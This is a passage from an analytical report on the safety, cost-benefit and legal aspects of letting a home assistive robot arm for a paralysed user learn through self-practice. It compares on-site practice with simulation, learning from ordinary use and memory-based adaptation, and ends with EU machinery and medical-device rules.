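A failed attempt in an empty room can still injure somebody hours later. If the robot drops a glass of water, a caregiver may slip on the puddle while lifting the user. Broken glass in the bedding is worse, because the user may lie on a splinter without feeling it. Practising with an empty, unbreakable cup removes both dangers.

Other hazards come from small changes in where things are. A stool pushed 20 cm into a doorway can block a wheelchair. So can a robot that stops there with a flat battery, and its wheels may lock when the power goes. If the arm drags the call button's cable off the bed rail, the user may not find out until she needs the button, after the caregiver has left. These dangers matter far more to her than to an able-bodied resident, who could step over the stool and pick up the button.

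A caregiver should secure the call button and any breathing equipment outside the arm's practice area, and keep that area away from the wheelchair's route. The robot can compare photographs taken before and after practice, but clear liquid on a pale floor barely shows in them, so a person should walk through the room and test the call button before the user goes back to bed. Practice should also stop while the battery still has enough charge for the rest of the day. A day's fetching takes 40 minutes of movement, at 20 requests of two minutes each.

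The policy may have changed while she was out. With an update every ten attempts, even one outing of 38 attempts produces three new versions. The simplest remedy is to keep two policies on the robot, one that changes with practice and a tested, frozen one that answers her requests. Somebody has to freeze and test a new version before it replaces the old one. Showing a rate below one hard contact in 100 attempts takes ten hours of tests, which at five hours a week adds two weeks to the four weeks of practice.

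The tests need a manikin in the bed, because an arm that sweeps across a bare pillow records no contact and would wrongly appear safe. Since a manikin is only a substitute for the user, an attendant should be with her the first few times the new version brings her a drink.

### Behind a closed door, or beyond the arm's reach

The robot gets many more hours of practice if it can also work while the user is at home but out of reach. If a woman spends three hours a day in the living room, a robot arm beside her bed could practise for about 20 hours a week. A robot on wheels could practise in the kitchen for two hours a night and reach 20 hours in ten nights, if she could sleep through the noise.

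The sensors must confirm that the door is closed and that the robot's room is otherwise empty. A caregiver starts the session after settling the person elsewhere, and a switch on the door ends it as soon as the door opens. The door must not lock, in case of fire or a medical emergency. If a visitor or a child walks in, the arm stops, and it starts again only after a caregiver has checked the room. A cat that slips in before the session could be harder to detect, since many sensors tuned for people would ignore it.

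Distance is a weaker barrier than a door. An arm that reaches 85 cm can't touch someone in a wheelchair two metres away, and virtual walls can shorten its reach further. But the wheelchair can move, and so can the robot if its base has wheels. A sensor would have to track the distance between them continuously, with a large enough margin for the chair to stop. If the arm takes half a second to detect the chair and stop, a chair moving at 1 m/s covers half a metre in that time. Objects can also leave the workspace while the arm stays inside it, and a dropped kettle, unlike a ball, is still dangerous at two metres.

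An arm mounted on a wheelchair can practise with its user out of reach only when the user is out of the chair. The man in the home feeding study spent every other day in bed, so such an arm would have had plenty of time to practise. An arm beside his bed could have practised only on the days when he got up.

A robot behind a door also can't fetch her cup. Her requests should interrupt practice, and the robot should then return with the tested policy loaded and its gripper empty. If the door is closed, somebody has to open it for the robot, and a caregiver who comes to do that could bring the drink instead.

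### An attendant at the stop button

The robot can learn some things only with the user there, and someone has to watch when it does. In the tests of feeding utensils described in *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), the leading occupational therapist of a residential home supervised the sessions to keep participants safe. Most participants were quadriplegic, and the others had limited arm movement or arm spasms.

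Their feeding device scooped along a fixed path, so the therapist could learn what a normal movement looked like. An exploring arm has no such normal pattern, so an attendant may not recognise a bad movement until it is well under way. If an alert attendant needs one second to notice a problem and react, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels 25 cm before it begins to stop, and one moving at 0.10 m/s travels 10 cm. Near her face, the attendant would press the stop button too late to prevent the first touch. The button works much better for harm that builds up over several seconds, such as a forearm settling on her chest, a ventilator hose being stretched or her becoming visibly afraid.

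The attendant also won't watch an arm pick up a cup for the 600th time as carefully as the first. A switch that the attendant has to hold down to keep the arm moving is safer than a stop button, because the arm stops if the attendant dozes off or lets go to answer the phone. Letting go should make the arm release its grip and withdraw, as with any other stop, and the attendant needs training in how to free the user by hand. The user should have her own stop signal, such as a sound or a long blink, that the attendant can hear or see.

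When the user is present, the sensors have to detect other people instead. If a grandchild comes in, the attendant should let go of the switch, since one person can't watch two people and the robot's arm. Sessions should start only when the user has said she is ready, and end when either she or the attendant wants to stop.

Attended practice for all 600 attempts would take 20 hours. *Use of professional home care in persons with spinal cord injury*, a Swiss study, found that people who used professional home care received a median of six hours a week. At that rate, the attempts would use up all of the user's professional care for more than three weeks, because the attendant could not wash or dress her during practice. In the running case, practice eventually saves two visits a day. If each visit takes five minutes, the household recovers the 20 hours only after 120 days. It makes more sense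 to limit attended practice to a few dozen attempts at the part of the task that requires her presence, after the arm has learned the rest elsewhere.

Researchers have little experience with any of this in real homes. Yang and colleagues write that relatively few robots have reached repeated use at home, and that researchers have tested much of the relevant technology in laboratories, where failures have minor consequences.

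### What practice without her cannot teach

More hours in an empty room don't solve every problem. Let $\theta$ stand for how this user's body responds to the robot: how far she can open her mouth, how stiffly her elbow bends and which touches set off a spasm. Let $D$ be everything the robot records while she is out. Her body has no influence on those recordings, so they are equally probable whatever $\theta$ is, and Bayes' rule gives

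$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)} = p(\theta)$$

Practising while the person is out of reach can make the robot much better at gripping the cup and carrying it level, because those skills depend on the cup. But even after 600 attempts, the robot has learned nothing new about her, such as whether she leans toward the straw or waits for it.

A manikin can partly stand in for the user during practice. It lies in the bed and can carry force sensors where the user's cheek or shin would be, so the robot can learn to keep clear of a body. But a manikin's jaw doesn't tire, and its arm doesn't stiffen when a cold gripper touches it. An engineer could add a motor that jerks the manikin's hand, but the motor would only replay spasms that somebody had already recorded. If the robot's new way of approaching the user provokes a different kind of spasm, the manikin will not show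 it.

Researchers have used volunteers, who can chew, turn their heads and say when something feels wrong, as a step towards testing with disabled users. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes tests with nine able-bodied people and then with eight people who had difficulty feeding themselves. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia, also used the robot at his home. During development, the robot also fed the first author over a long period.

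In an earlier experiment, described in *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2016), Evans commanded a robot in Georgia from his home in California as it fed yogurt to an able-bodied person. He could judge the controls and the robot's behaviour while someone else bore the risk. This would be a good way for a user to find out how a learning robot behaves before letting it near her.

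A volunteer eating the yogurt could lean in to meet the spoon and pull back from a bad approach. A policy trained on volunteers may depend on that help. It might stop the spoon 2 cm short, because volunteers always closed the gap, and then fail with a user who can't move her neck. Volunteers could try to keep still, but people flinch without meaning to, and their flinches would hide the failures that matter most for that user.

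## What is lost if exploration is forbidden, and what can replace it

A ban on exploration would make most of these precautions unnecessary. The manufacturer would freeze the policy before delivery, and the arm would move only when its user asked for something. She would have to accept whatever success rate the frozen policy had in her room.

### The case for a ban

A failed fetch means a wait for a caregiver, which is far less serious than a broken bone or minutes without a ventilator, because nobody can undo those.

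The risk is also harder to measure with a learning arm, because each update can make earlier test results out of date.

Small risks add up across many homes. If a company sells 1,000 arms and each makes 600 practice attempts, that is 600,000 attempts. At one serious injury per 100,000 attempts, about six users would be seriously hurt. The company could instead have arms practise on manikins in a few test bedrooms and send every household the same tested policy.

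A ban is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can compare the policy file on the arm with the one the manufacturer tested. To check a shield or a virtual wall, the inspector would have to visit the bedroom and see whether the robot's map includes the tray.

Finally, the need for practice in the home may be temporary. General policies are improving, so next year's frozen version may succeed as often as this year's would after 600 practice attempts.

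These are good arguments against practice within the user's reach, but weaker ones against practice in an empty home, where a failed attempt can't touch her. They also don't account for what the frozen policy does in the meantime.

### How frozen policies do in unfamiliar surroundings

Figure itself reported the 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes. Benchmarks offer more controlled comparisons, though mostly in simulators. *X2Real* (2026) tested four general policies in simulated settings like those they had trained on, and all four did worse when the settings were randomly changed. One of them, wall-oss-preview, built by the benchmark's developers, fell from 53.9% to 34.3%.

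The drop can be much larger. *RoboACE* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports that $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, succeeds 96.9% of the time on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark whose tasks it was trained on. On three altered versions of LIBERO, it scores 92.0%, 60.5% and 11.5%. A robot that scores well in the manufacturer's tests may therefore still fail often in a bedroom that differs from the test rooms.

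An average can also hide uneven skills. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, on a robot benchmark called RoboDojo without training it to control a robot. Astra succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on average, 3.14 percentage points more than the best public robot policy. It pushed a T-shaped block into place 60% of the time, while no public policy succeeded more than 0.7% of the time. It never succeeded at another task, which one public policy completed 90% of the time. A user who needs three or four particular tasks done can't tell from an average whether the arm will do them.

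Partial success may not help her either. *X2Real* also scores how far each policy gets through a task. One policy, DreamZero, completed fewer than 5% of the tasks in familiar settings but scored about 34 for progress, half of wall-oss-preview's score. If the arm picks up a cup in a bedroom and leaves it on the duvet, she may be worse off than if it had never touched the cup.

A frozen policy does not learn from any of this. If sunlight makes the arm misjudge the cup's handle, the arm will repeat the mistake every sunny morning. An able-bodied owner would draw the curtain, but this user has to call somebody to do it.

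In the running case, the arm with its learning frozen fails beside her four times a day, or 1,460 times a year, usually within reach of the bed and often with a cup in its gripper. Practice in an empty home would add about 90 failures. Anyone who wants to ban practice because failures are dangerous has to explain why the 1,460 are acceptable.

### When practice pays for itself

Let $N$ be the number of practice attempts and $U$ the number of later uses. The failure rate is $f_0$ before practice and $f_1$ after it. If a practice attempt does harm $h_p$ on average and a failure in use does harm $h_f$, practice reduces total harm when

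$$N\,h_p < (f_0 - f_1)\,U\,h_f$$

At 20 requests a day, the robot handles 7,300 a year. Cutting its failure rate from 20% to 10% avoids 730 failures in that time, so 600 practice attempts prevent more harm than they cause within a year if each does less than about 1.2 times the harm of a failed fetch. Most practice attempts succeed and may do no harm. If only the 90 that fail do any, each could be about eight times as harmful as a failed fetch before practice caused more harm than it prevented.

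The answer changes a good deal with the inputs.

| Change to the running case | Failures avoided | Practice attempts | Break-even value of $h_p/h_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 730 | 600 | 1.2 |
| Practice and testing take up the first six weeks of the year | 646 | 600 | 1.1 |
| The improved policy stays in use for three years | 2,190 | 600 | 3.7 |
| The company replaces the policy after 60 days | 120 | 600 | 0.2 |
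| The user asks for the cup five times a day | 183 | 600 | 0.3 |
| The failure rate falls only from 20% to 18% | 146 | 600 | 0.2 |
| The failure rate falls from 50% to 25% | 1,825 | 600 | 3.0 |
| Practice takes 1,920 attempts, as with RECAP's boxes | 730 | 1,920 | 0.4 |

Practice makes most sense for a task the user needs many times a day and the arm does badly. It makes little sense for a rare task, or shortly before the company sends out a new model that won't retain what the old one learned.

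Injuries are harder to put into the formula. Suppose a failed fetch counts as 1 and an injury as 1,000. If the arm practises within the user's reach, practice breaks even when about 0.12% of attempts cause an injury, assuming it does no other harm. An arm that made 0.01 hard contacts per attempt, the most a limit of 0.01 would allow, would exceed that injury rate if more than about one contact in eight caused an injury. The risk is much lower in an empty home, and comes mostly from what the arm leaves behind.

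Injuries during ordinary use strengthen the case for practice. If one failed fetch in 1,000 injures the user, the harm counted for each failure doubles from 1 to 2, and the acceptable harm per practice attempt also doubles. However, an arm that is dangerous when it fails a request will probably be dangerous when it fails in practice, so these injuries mainly support practising while the user is out of reach.

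The formula also leaves out any harm done during successful uses. If practice makes the arm quicker but slightly rougher, and this adds one injury per 10,000 uses, the average over 7,300 uses is 0.73 injuries, or 730 on the scale above, which cancels the whole benefit. A test of a few hundred attempts would almost certainly miss a change that small. The new policy therefore needs the same force and speed limits as the old one, even when the practice itself is harmless.

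Caregivers' time is easier to count. At five minutes a visit, 730 avoided failures save about 61 hours a year. Practice in an empty home might take eight hours of somebody's time, at half an hour on the room for each of 16 outings. Attended practice would take 20 hours. Either way, the household saves more time than it spends within the year, if practice does halve the failures.

The formula captures independence less well. Someone who has to ask for nearly everything may care a great deal about getting a drink without asking, and the fourth failure of the day may be worse than the first. Users in earlier feeding research wanted about 80% success, and a user might give up on an arm that falls below some such threshold. If she gave up on an arm that succeeds 70% of the time, she would avoid 2,190 failures a year but lose 5,110 successful fetches. A ban that keeps an arm just below her threshold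 could therefore harm her far more than the formula predicts.

The formula also doesn't determine whether the trade is fair, and she could agree with every number and still refuse. At the break-even point for injuries, she can expect 0.73 injuries in exchange for 730 drinks that arrive on time.

### Learning from ordinary use

The arm can collect data without practising by recording what happens when it carries out requests. A training program can then learn from the recordings. At 20 requests a day, this yields 600 attempts in a month without any extra movement. The recordings also show how the user responds, which practice in an empty room does not.

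*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system called ROBO-COP that learns in roughly this way. For each task, an AI model writes a short program that combines scripted motions with calls to a VLA. Two automatic judges then split the recording of the robot's attempt into separate skills, such as picking up a cup, and keep the ones that went well. A good grasp becomes training material even if the robot dropped the cup afterwards. Another model decides when the material is worth training on.

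The retrained VLA is only a candidate at first. ROBO-COP tries it for a set number of attempts, $W$, and keeps the old version as a fallback. To be adopted, the candidate has to satisfy

$$\text{succ}(W) \ge b - \delta_{\text{task}} \quad\text{and}\quad r_c(s) \ge r_{\text{old}}(s) - \delta_{\text{skill}}$$

Here $b$ is the recent success rate with the old version, and $r_c(s)$ and $r_{\text{old}}(s)$ are the rates at which the candidate and the old version complete a skill $s$ that an earlier update improved. The two $\delta$ terms allow for small losses. A reviewing model also checks whether the candidate has improved at the skills it was trained for.

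Across ten simulated tasks, ROBO-COP succeeded in 73.8% of test attempts. The same system with a frozen VLA succeeded in 64.8%, so learning added 9.0 percentage points. Much of this gain depended on being selective about which updates to install, since a version that retrained after every 30 attempts and installed every result gained only 1.0 point. ROBO-COP rejected 5 of its 12 candidate updates. On four tasks it rejected the first candidate, and on three of those the version that installed everything ended up worse than the frozen system.

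It is less clear how much of the gain came from changing the VLA. ROBO-COP adopted an update on six tasks, where it finished 11.3 points ahead of the frozen system. On the other four, it kept the original VLA and still finished 5.5 points ahead. The two systems differed on those four tasks only in their notes from earlier attempts and in what happened during their runs, so notes and luck may also explain part of the gain on the other six. Learning seems to have hurt performance on the three tasks that the VLA could already do by itself, where ROBO-COP scored 80.0% and the frozen system scored 89.3%.

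Zhang and colleagues also ran 50 learning attempts and 20 tests on each of three tasks with a real arm. Average success rose from 38.3% to 50.0%. The whole gain came from moving a pot's lid and contents, which went from 7 successes in 20 to 14, a difference that chance alone would produce about 6% of the time. On another task, ROBO-COP rejected its candidate and matched the frozen system's success rate.

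ROBO-COP skipped training on the last task. When the researchers forced an update and installed it without testing, the arm succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts, compared with 8 of 20 with the unchanged policy. This fits the simulated results, but two equally good policies would differ by that much about 30% of the time.

For a user in bed, the risky period is when the candidate carries out her real requests. Zhang and colleagues used only ten trial attempts on the real arm, far too few to show that hard contacts are rare. ROBO-COP's tests also measure success, so a candidate that brushed her face on the way to the cup could pass. Before carrying out her requests, a candidate should have to pass a separate contact test with a manikin.

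Bad candidates that do no harm would cause her little trouble. Suppose 12 candidates each handle ten requests, and the five that are later rejected fail 20 percentage points more often than the old version. Those five would add ten failures, compared with the 730 a year that successful learning would avoid in the running case.

The main weakness of learning from ordinary use is that the arm gets data only on what it already does. Zhang and colleagues note that ROBO-COP can learn only skills that its VLA or scripted motions already perform at least in part. If the arm always grips the cup from above, it will not learn from a month of requests whether gripping the handle would be better.

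A learner could estimate the value of the handle grip from the recordings, but the estimate would be a guess. When a program picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one it has overestimated, and without a trial nothing corrects the mistake. Designers usually subtract a penalty from the estimates for actions with little data. This keeps the new policy close to the old one, which is safer but limits how much it can improve.

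### Practising in a copy of the room

A simulator lets the robot try the handle without dropping a real cup. *RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs only one recording of a robot doing the task successfully, made with a camera that measures depth. An AI model uses the recording to build a simulated copy of the table and objects. The final positions in the recording define success, and a person confirms this definition.

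A program then replays the recorded commands in the copy. If the simulated gripper misses an apple that the real one picked up, the copy is wrong. The program also compares the outlines of the simulated objects with those in the recording. Once the copy passes these checks, a coding agent writes a control program, runs it, finds the step that failed and revises it. This takes 100 to 320 simulated attempts per task. The researchers freeze the finished program before it runs on a real robot.

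On eight tabletop tasks, such as stacking cups and opening a drawer, the finished programs succeeded in 97% of simulated tests with objects in new positions, compared with 27% for the agent's first drafts. On four real robots, the finished programs succeeded in 223 of 280 trials (80%). The rate was 95% on a two-armed Franka but 33% on a humanoid, whose body shifts whenever its arms move. Sun and colleagues did not run the first drafts on the real robots, so the gain on hardware is unmeasured, though it is probably large.

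They also checked whether the copy predicts what a real robot will do. On the robot that had made the recordings, the simulated and real outcomes matched in 95% of 80 trials. That is only slightly better than always predicting success, which would have been right 91% of the time because the robot succeeded in 73 of the 80. The evidence from another robot is stronger. The simulated and real outcomes matched in 90% of its trials, while always predicting success would have been right in 76%.

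At a bedside, the user or a caregiver could steer the arm to the cup once, and nearly all the failures would then happen in simulation. The simulation has to be accurate, though. When Sun and colleagues made the simulated table 2 cm too low, a poor program for stacking cups happened to release them at the right height. It succeeded in 98% of its practice attempts, so the agent found nothing to fix. When tested in an accurate simulation, the programs from three such runs succeeded 18% to 20% of the time, compared with 96% after practice in the accurate simulation.

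The replay check flagged every table that was too low, and 13 of the 16 errors in size or height that broke a skill. But while a table stays where it is, a mattress can sink by more than 2 cm when someone lies on it, so a copy made in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon.

One recording also can't show how heavy or slippery things are, so Sun and colleagues had the robot practise with a range of weights and friction levels. Moving a mug into a box then worked even when the objects were three times as heavy, but opening a drawer never worked at that weight. RESET doesn't handle cloth, which rules out dressing and makes the bedclothes a problem.

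Better results in simulation don't always mean more successes on hardware. In *RLinf-VLA*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in several simulators and raised one VLA's success rate on a set of pick-and-place tasks from 28% to 98%. In their only physical test, a robot closed a drawer in 8 of 10 attempts both before and after the simulated training.

Ten attempts are too few to rule out a real improvement, since a policy that scores 8 out of 10 could have a true success rate from about 44% to 97%. The trained robot did push the drawer more directly, without the unnecessary turns it had copied from human operators, but a more direct movement is not always safer near a person.

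Practice in a simulator can also improve the software around a VLA while the VLA's weights, the numbers inside its network, stay fixed. In *RoboACE*, one AI agent picks practice tasks that expose weaknesses, another tries to solve those tasks, and two other programs rewrite the instructions and tools that the agents use. On two versions of LIBERO, the revised system scored 74.0% and 30.5%, compared with 60.5% and 11.5% for $\pi_{0.5}$ alone.

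At first, the added software cut success on ordinary LIBERO from 96.9% to 63.5%, and only later revisions raised it to 99.0%. Zhao and colleagues tested everything in simulation and report one development run, so it is not yet clear how much would carry over to a real arm.

### Practising in a predicted video

Some researchers replace the simulator with a neural network that predicts what the cameras will show next. Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, use two such networks. The robot's own model produces a video of the task going well, together with the arm movements that are supposed to achieve it. A separate network, which stays frozen, predicts what those movements would really lead to. The reward is higher when the two videos agree and when the last frame looks like a picture of the finished task:

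$$r = -\lambda_1 \cdot (\text{difference between the videos}) - \lambda_2 \cdot (\text{difference from the goal picture})$$

The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two parts, and both differences are averages over pixels. Training changes only the part of the robot's model that produces movements, so the model can't raise its reward by generating an easier video.

This addressed a mismatch between the imagined videos and the predicted results of the movements. After ordinary training on demonstrations, the videos showed a finished task about half the time, but the predicted results showed one in no more than 13% of cases. On a real arm, training with the video reward raised average success over four tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. Success at closing a laptop rose from 22% to 68%, and at nesting four cups from 33.3% to 83.3%. The robot made no physical attempts during this training,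 although people had first given it between 40 and 200 demonstrations of each task.

This is the largest gain measured on hardware among these alternatives, but the method has no direct way to determine when to stop. Predicted success peaked after about 9 to 11 updates and then fell. Qiao and colleagues suspect that the policy had moved beyond what the frozen network could predict well, in which case the network's predictions would have become unreliable. Someone would still have to test the resulting policy on a real arm.

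A reward based on pixels also measures very little of the harm a robot can do. If the gripper presses 5 mm further into the user's cheek, only a few pixels change, and a hand hidden under the duvet doesn't change any. Qiao and colleagues point out that the predicted videos contain no information about physics, and leave physical limits to future work.

### Adapting without changing the weights

A robot can also adapt by remembering its recent attempts. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory module to a VLA. During training, the module receives sequences in which a robot's attempts gradually improve, along with the reward for each attempt, and learns how behaviour should change after a success or a failure. In use, all the weights stay fixed and only the contents of the memory change.

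The researchers tested this on a real arm that put fruit into a bowl or onto a plate, in 45 runs of four consecutive attempts each. The original VLA succeeded in 21 of 45 attempts. With the memory module, the arm succeeded in 19 of the 45 first attempts, 22 of the second, 27 of the third and 28 of the fourth. By the fourth attempt, its success rate was higher than the original VLA's by 26.7 percentage points for starfruit, 13.3 for apples and 6.7 for grapes. Each fruit had only 15 runs, so the gain for grapes is a single extra success.

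Four attempts are far fewer than 600, and the arm can make them while answering requests. In another test, Shi and colleagues told the arm to put a power adapter on "the plate" when there were two plates, and rewarded it only for choosing the right one. Its success rate rose quickly after the first attempt. A user could similarly teach the arm where she likes her cup, if she has a way to tell it whether it chose the right place.

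VLRLA also shows that a ban has to specify what must stay fixed. The policy is frozen in that its weights don't change, so an inspector comparing the weight files would find no difference. Yet the arm moves differently on the fourth attempt than on the first, and a test with an empty memory doesn't cover what the arm does with a full one. ROBO-COP's written notes and the revised instructions in *RoboACE* have the same effect. A rule meant to keep untested movements away from the user would have to cover memory and software as well as weights.

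One advantage of memory over retraining is that a caregiver can erase it. If the arm starts to behave oddly, deleting its memory restores the version the manufacturer tested.

### Simulating damage, and why bodies are harder

Most simulators register whether the robot finished the task and ignore what it broke on the way. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, added damage to two household simulators. Each object starts with a health of 100 and loses some when the robot hits, squeezes, heats or wets it too much. The mechanical damage at each moment is

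$$d = \Lambda\,\max\big(\alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp} - \mathcal{E},\ 0\big)$$

where $F_{\parallel}$ is the force that changes the object's motion, as in a knock, and $F_{\perp}$ is the remaining force, as when the robot squeezes the object against a wall. The threshold $\mathcal{E}$ and the constants $\Lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the material, and people set them by hand.

GR00T, a general policy from Nvidia, opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of runs, but without damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of runs, 8% of them without damage. The damage thresholds are approximate, so these figures may overstate the damage. Even so, they suggest that counting only failures, as the break-even formula does, could badly underestimate the harm a frozen policy does in ordinary use.

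Training can take damage into account. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on all the demonstrations that people had given without seeing the damage, and another on only the demonstrations that caused none. On a real arm that shelved a cereal box and poured water, the first policy behaved unsafely in 75% of trials, for example by toppling a fragile object or spilling water on a laptop, and the second did so in 15%. Task completion was about the same, at 70% and 75%. With 20 trials per policy, this is good evidence that simulated damage can teach a real robot to be more careful with objects.

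None of the things damaged in these tests was a person. The formula separates knocks from squeezes, so a designer could add a hand with a lower tolerance for being squeezed. But it counts nothing below the threshold, so it would miss the light, lasting pressure that causes ulcers. A model of skin would need a threshold that falls the longer the pressure lasts.

The contact itself is also hard to simulate. Robot simulators usually treat a cup and a table as rigid shapes that touch at a few points. Flesh changes shape, so a simulator has to divide it into thousands of small pieces joined by springs. For a simple method to remain stable, each time step must be shorter than about

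$$\Delta t = 2\sqrt{\frac{m}{k}}$$

where $m$ is the mass of a piece and $k$ the stiffness of its spring. For a piece of 0.1 g and a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre, this is 0.14 milliseconds, so a two-minute attempt takes about 850,000 steps. More elaborate methods can take longer steps but do more work in each.

Faster computers would help with that, but not with finding the right numbers for a particular person. Skin, fat and muscle each yield differently, they stiffen as they compress, and muscle stiffens further during a spasm. Peak force grows with the square root of stiffness, so a simulator set to a quarter of the true stiffness predicts half the true force. With the figures used earlier, a 4 kg arm that hits with 71 newtons, just over the proposed impact limit for the jaw muscle, would appear to hit with 35, well below it.

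An engineer also can't check the simulation the way RESET does, because that requires a recording of the real contact, and nobody should press a robot arm hard into the user's cheek to get one. A therapist could measure how her skin gives under a light touch, but this would underestimate how stiff it becomes when pressed harder.

Simulated practice is therefore better for teaching an arm to keep away from a body than for learning how hard it may press. The simulator can end an attempt and count it as a failure whenever the arm enters a wide zone around a simulated body, which requires only that the body's position and size be roughly right. Feeding, wiping and dressing need contact, so the simulator can help with the approach while the controller limits the force.

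### What on-site practice would still add

These methods differ in what they need from the home.

| Method | What it needs from the robot or the home | Success on a real robot without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBO-COP | 50 attempts per task, all of them requests | 38.3% | 50.0% |
| RESET | One successful recording per task | Not measured | 80% |
| Video prediction (Qiao and colleagues) | 40 to 200 demonstrations per task | 43.4% | 75.1% |
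| VLRLA, fruit tasks | A few attempts in a row, each with a reward | 46.7% | 62.2% |
| RLinf-VLA, drawer | 20 real demonstrations, then simulated training | 80% | 80% |

The percentages come from different tasks and robots, so they can't show which method is best. Every test used objects, with no disabled person nearby. Still, four of the five methods reached or improved on a useful success rate without any self-practice, which weakens the claim that banning self-practice leaves the user with a robot that fails as often as it did on the first day.

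The break-even calculation should compare on-site practice with the best alternative, which is seldom a policy that never changes. Suppose that learning from ordinary use and a simulated copy of the room raises the arm's success rate from 80% to 87%. On-site practice that then raises it to 90% avoids 219 failures a year, rather than the 730 it would avoid starting from 80%. If that practice still takes 600 attempts, each can do at most about 0.4 times the harm of a failed fetch for the practice to break even within a year. If the earlier learning leaves only the grip on the handle to work out, and 100 attempts are enough, the limit rises to about 2.2 times.

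## What standards, law and consent require of a robot that changes itself

Neither the European Union nor the United States forbids companies from selling a home robot that keeps learning. Both regulate such robots mainly through rules written for machinery and medical equipment. Which rules apply depends largely on what the manufacturer says the robot is for.

### When an arm is a medical device

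In EU law, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for certain medical purposes, such as compensating for an injury or disability. A robot arm sold to help people with tetraplegia feed themselves fits this definition fairly well. The same arm sold to the general public as a household helper probably doesn't, even if the buyer is paralysed. The US definition also depends on intended use.

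In Europe, a manufacturer probably can't avoid the rules on self-changing machines by calling an assistive arm a medical device. A medical device that is also a machine must meet the EU's machinery requirements too, wherever those are more specific. Even as a medical device, the arm might well be in the lowest-risk class, as electric wheelchairs are, and manufacturers assess their own products in that class.

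### Standards written for other robots

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the EU, the law presumes that a manufacturer who follows an officially listed standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The closest fit for a non-medical arm is ISO 13482, published in 2014 for personal care robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes the final draft of its replacement, which covers physical contact between people and robots. DIN's *Robotics*, a page from the German standards body, shows that the new title refers to "service robots". iTeh's standards catalogue page, which has the same title as ISO's, lists the revision as not yet published and registered for formal approval. The draft excludes medical applications, so an arm sold to compensate for paralysis could fall outside it. A separate medical standard, IEC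 80601-2-78, covers robots that physically interact with patients to support impaired movement, but it may not cover an arm that fetches a cup without touching the user.

Designers of home robots borrow their contact limits from industry. According to OEM Magazine, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is the first major revision since 2011 and absorbs ISO/TS 15066, the earlier document on robots that work beside people. In a factory, an employer decides who may approach the robot and trains them. Nobody does this in a bedroom, so engineers who apply the limits there rely on their own judgement, without support from the standard.

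ISO has also begun a standard on safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. The page *Robotics — Safety requirements* from DPS, the Albanian standards body, lists it as a working draft in January 2026. The draft excludes medical devices and any robot that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers, so it would add little to the requirements for a bedside arm.

### A defined task and movement space

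The most specific legal rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Shops may keep selling products that manufacturers placed on the market under the older directive before that date. The regulation covers products supplied free of charge, so a company can't avoid it by running a free pilot. It exempts household appliances that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio rules, but doesn't define "household appliance". A tidying robot with Wi-Fi might be exempt, but an arm that feeds someone seems less likely to be.

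The regulation has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Safety software must be able to record data about its decisions, and the manufacturer must arrange for this data to be kept for a year. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution.

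In the running case, the defined task could be fetching a cup, and the defined space could be everything outside a barred zone around the woman's head and chest. The arm would be allowed to practise gripping the cup by its handle, but not to teach itself to wipe her mouth, even with very little force. However, the regulation does not specify how precisely the task must be defined, so a manufacturer could define it as "household help", which would rule out very little.

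Another requirement, from the European Union, could restrict learning much more. It bars changes to a machine's "settings or rules", including changes during its learning phase, if they could lead to hazardous situations. This may protect only safety settings, such as a cap on force. If it also covers the weights of a policy, it would forbid an update that shifts the arm's path toward the bed. The broader reading has some support because one passage mentions the limits of safety functions, but a second isn't restricted to them.

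A shield or a force cap outside the learner should satisfy either reading, as long as it prevents hazardous movements whatever the policy learns. An arm protected only by a cost limit in its training would have more trouble satisfying either, because its careful behaviour is part of the policy and each update can change it.

It isn't clear which machines count as self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition and argues that the term covers much more than many technologists would assume. SafeLoop's danger predictor, for example, learned from data but doesn't change in use. If it counts as self-evolving, the manufacturer needs an outside body to assess it, because the regulation requires this for self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure safety. An arm that learns its policy but has fixed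 code for its safety functions avoids that category. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to keep learning out of the safety system, which is also the safer design.

Some of the general requirements assume that people can move. If neither the operator nor the control system can make sure that the danger zone is empty, the machine must give a warning before it starts, and people must have time to leave or prevent the start. The woman in bed can't leave, so she needs a means of preventing the start that she can physically use. The emergency stop must be "quickly accessible", but the regulation doesn't specify to whom. The regulation allows a stop to trigger protective movements, so an arm could release a trapped hand before the arm's power goes off.

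The regulation also calls for manufacturers to reduce psychological stress and, where relevant, to have a self-evolving machine tell "operators" what it is about to do and why. The woman is arguably an operator when she asks for the cup, but when the arm practises unasked she is an "exposed person", and the duty to explain doesn't clearly extend to her.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

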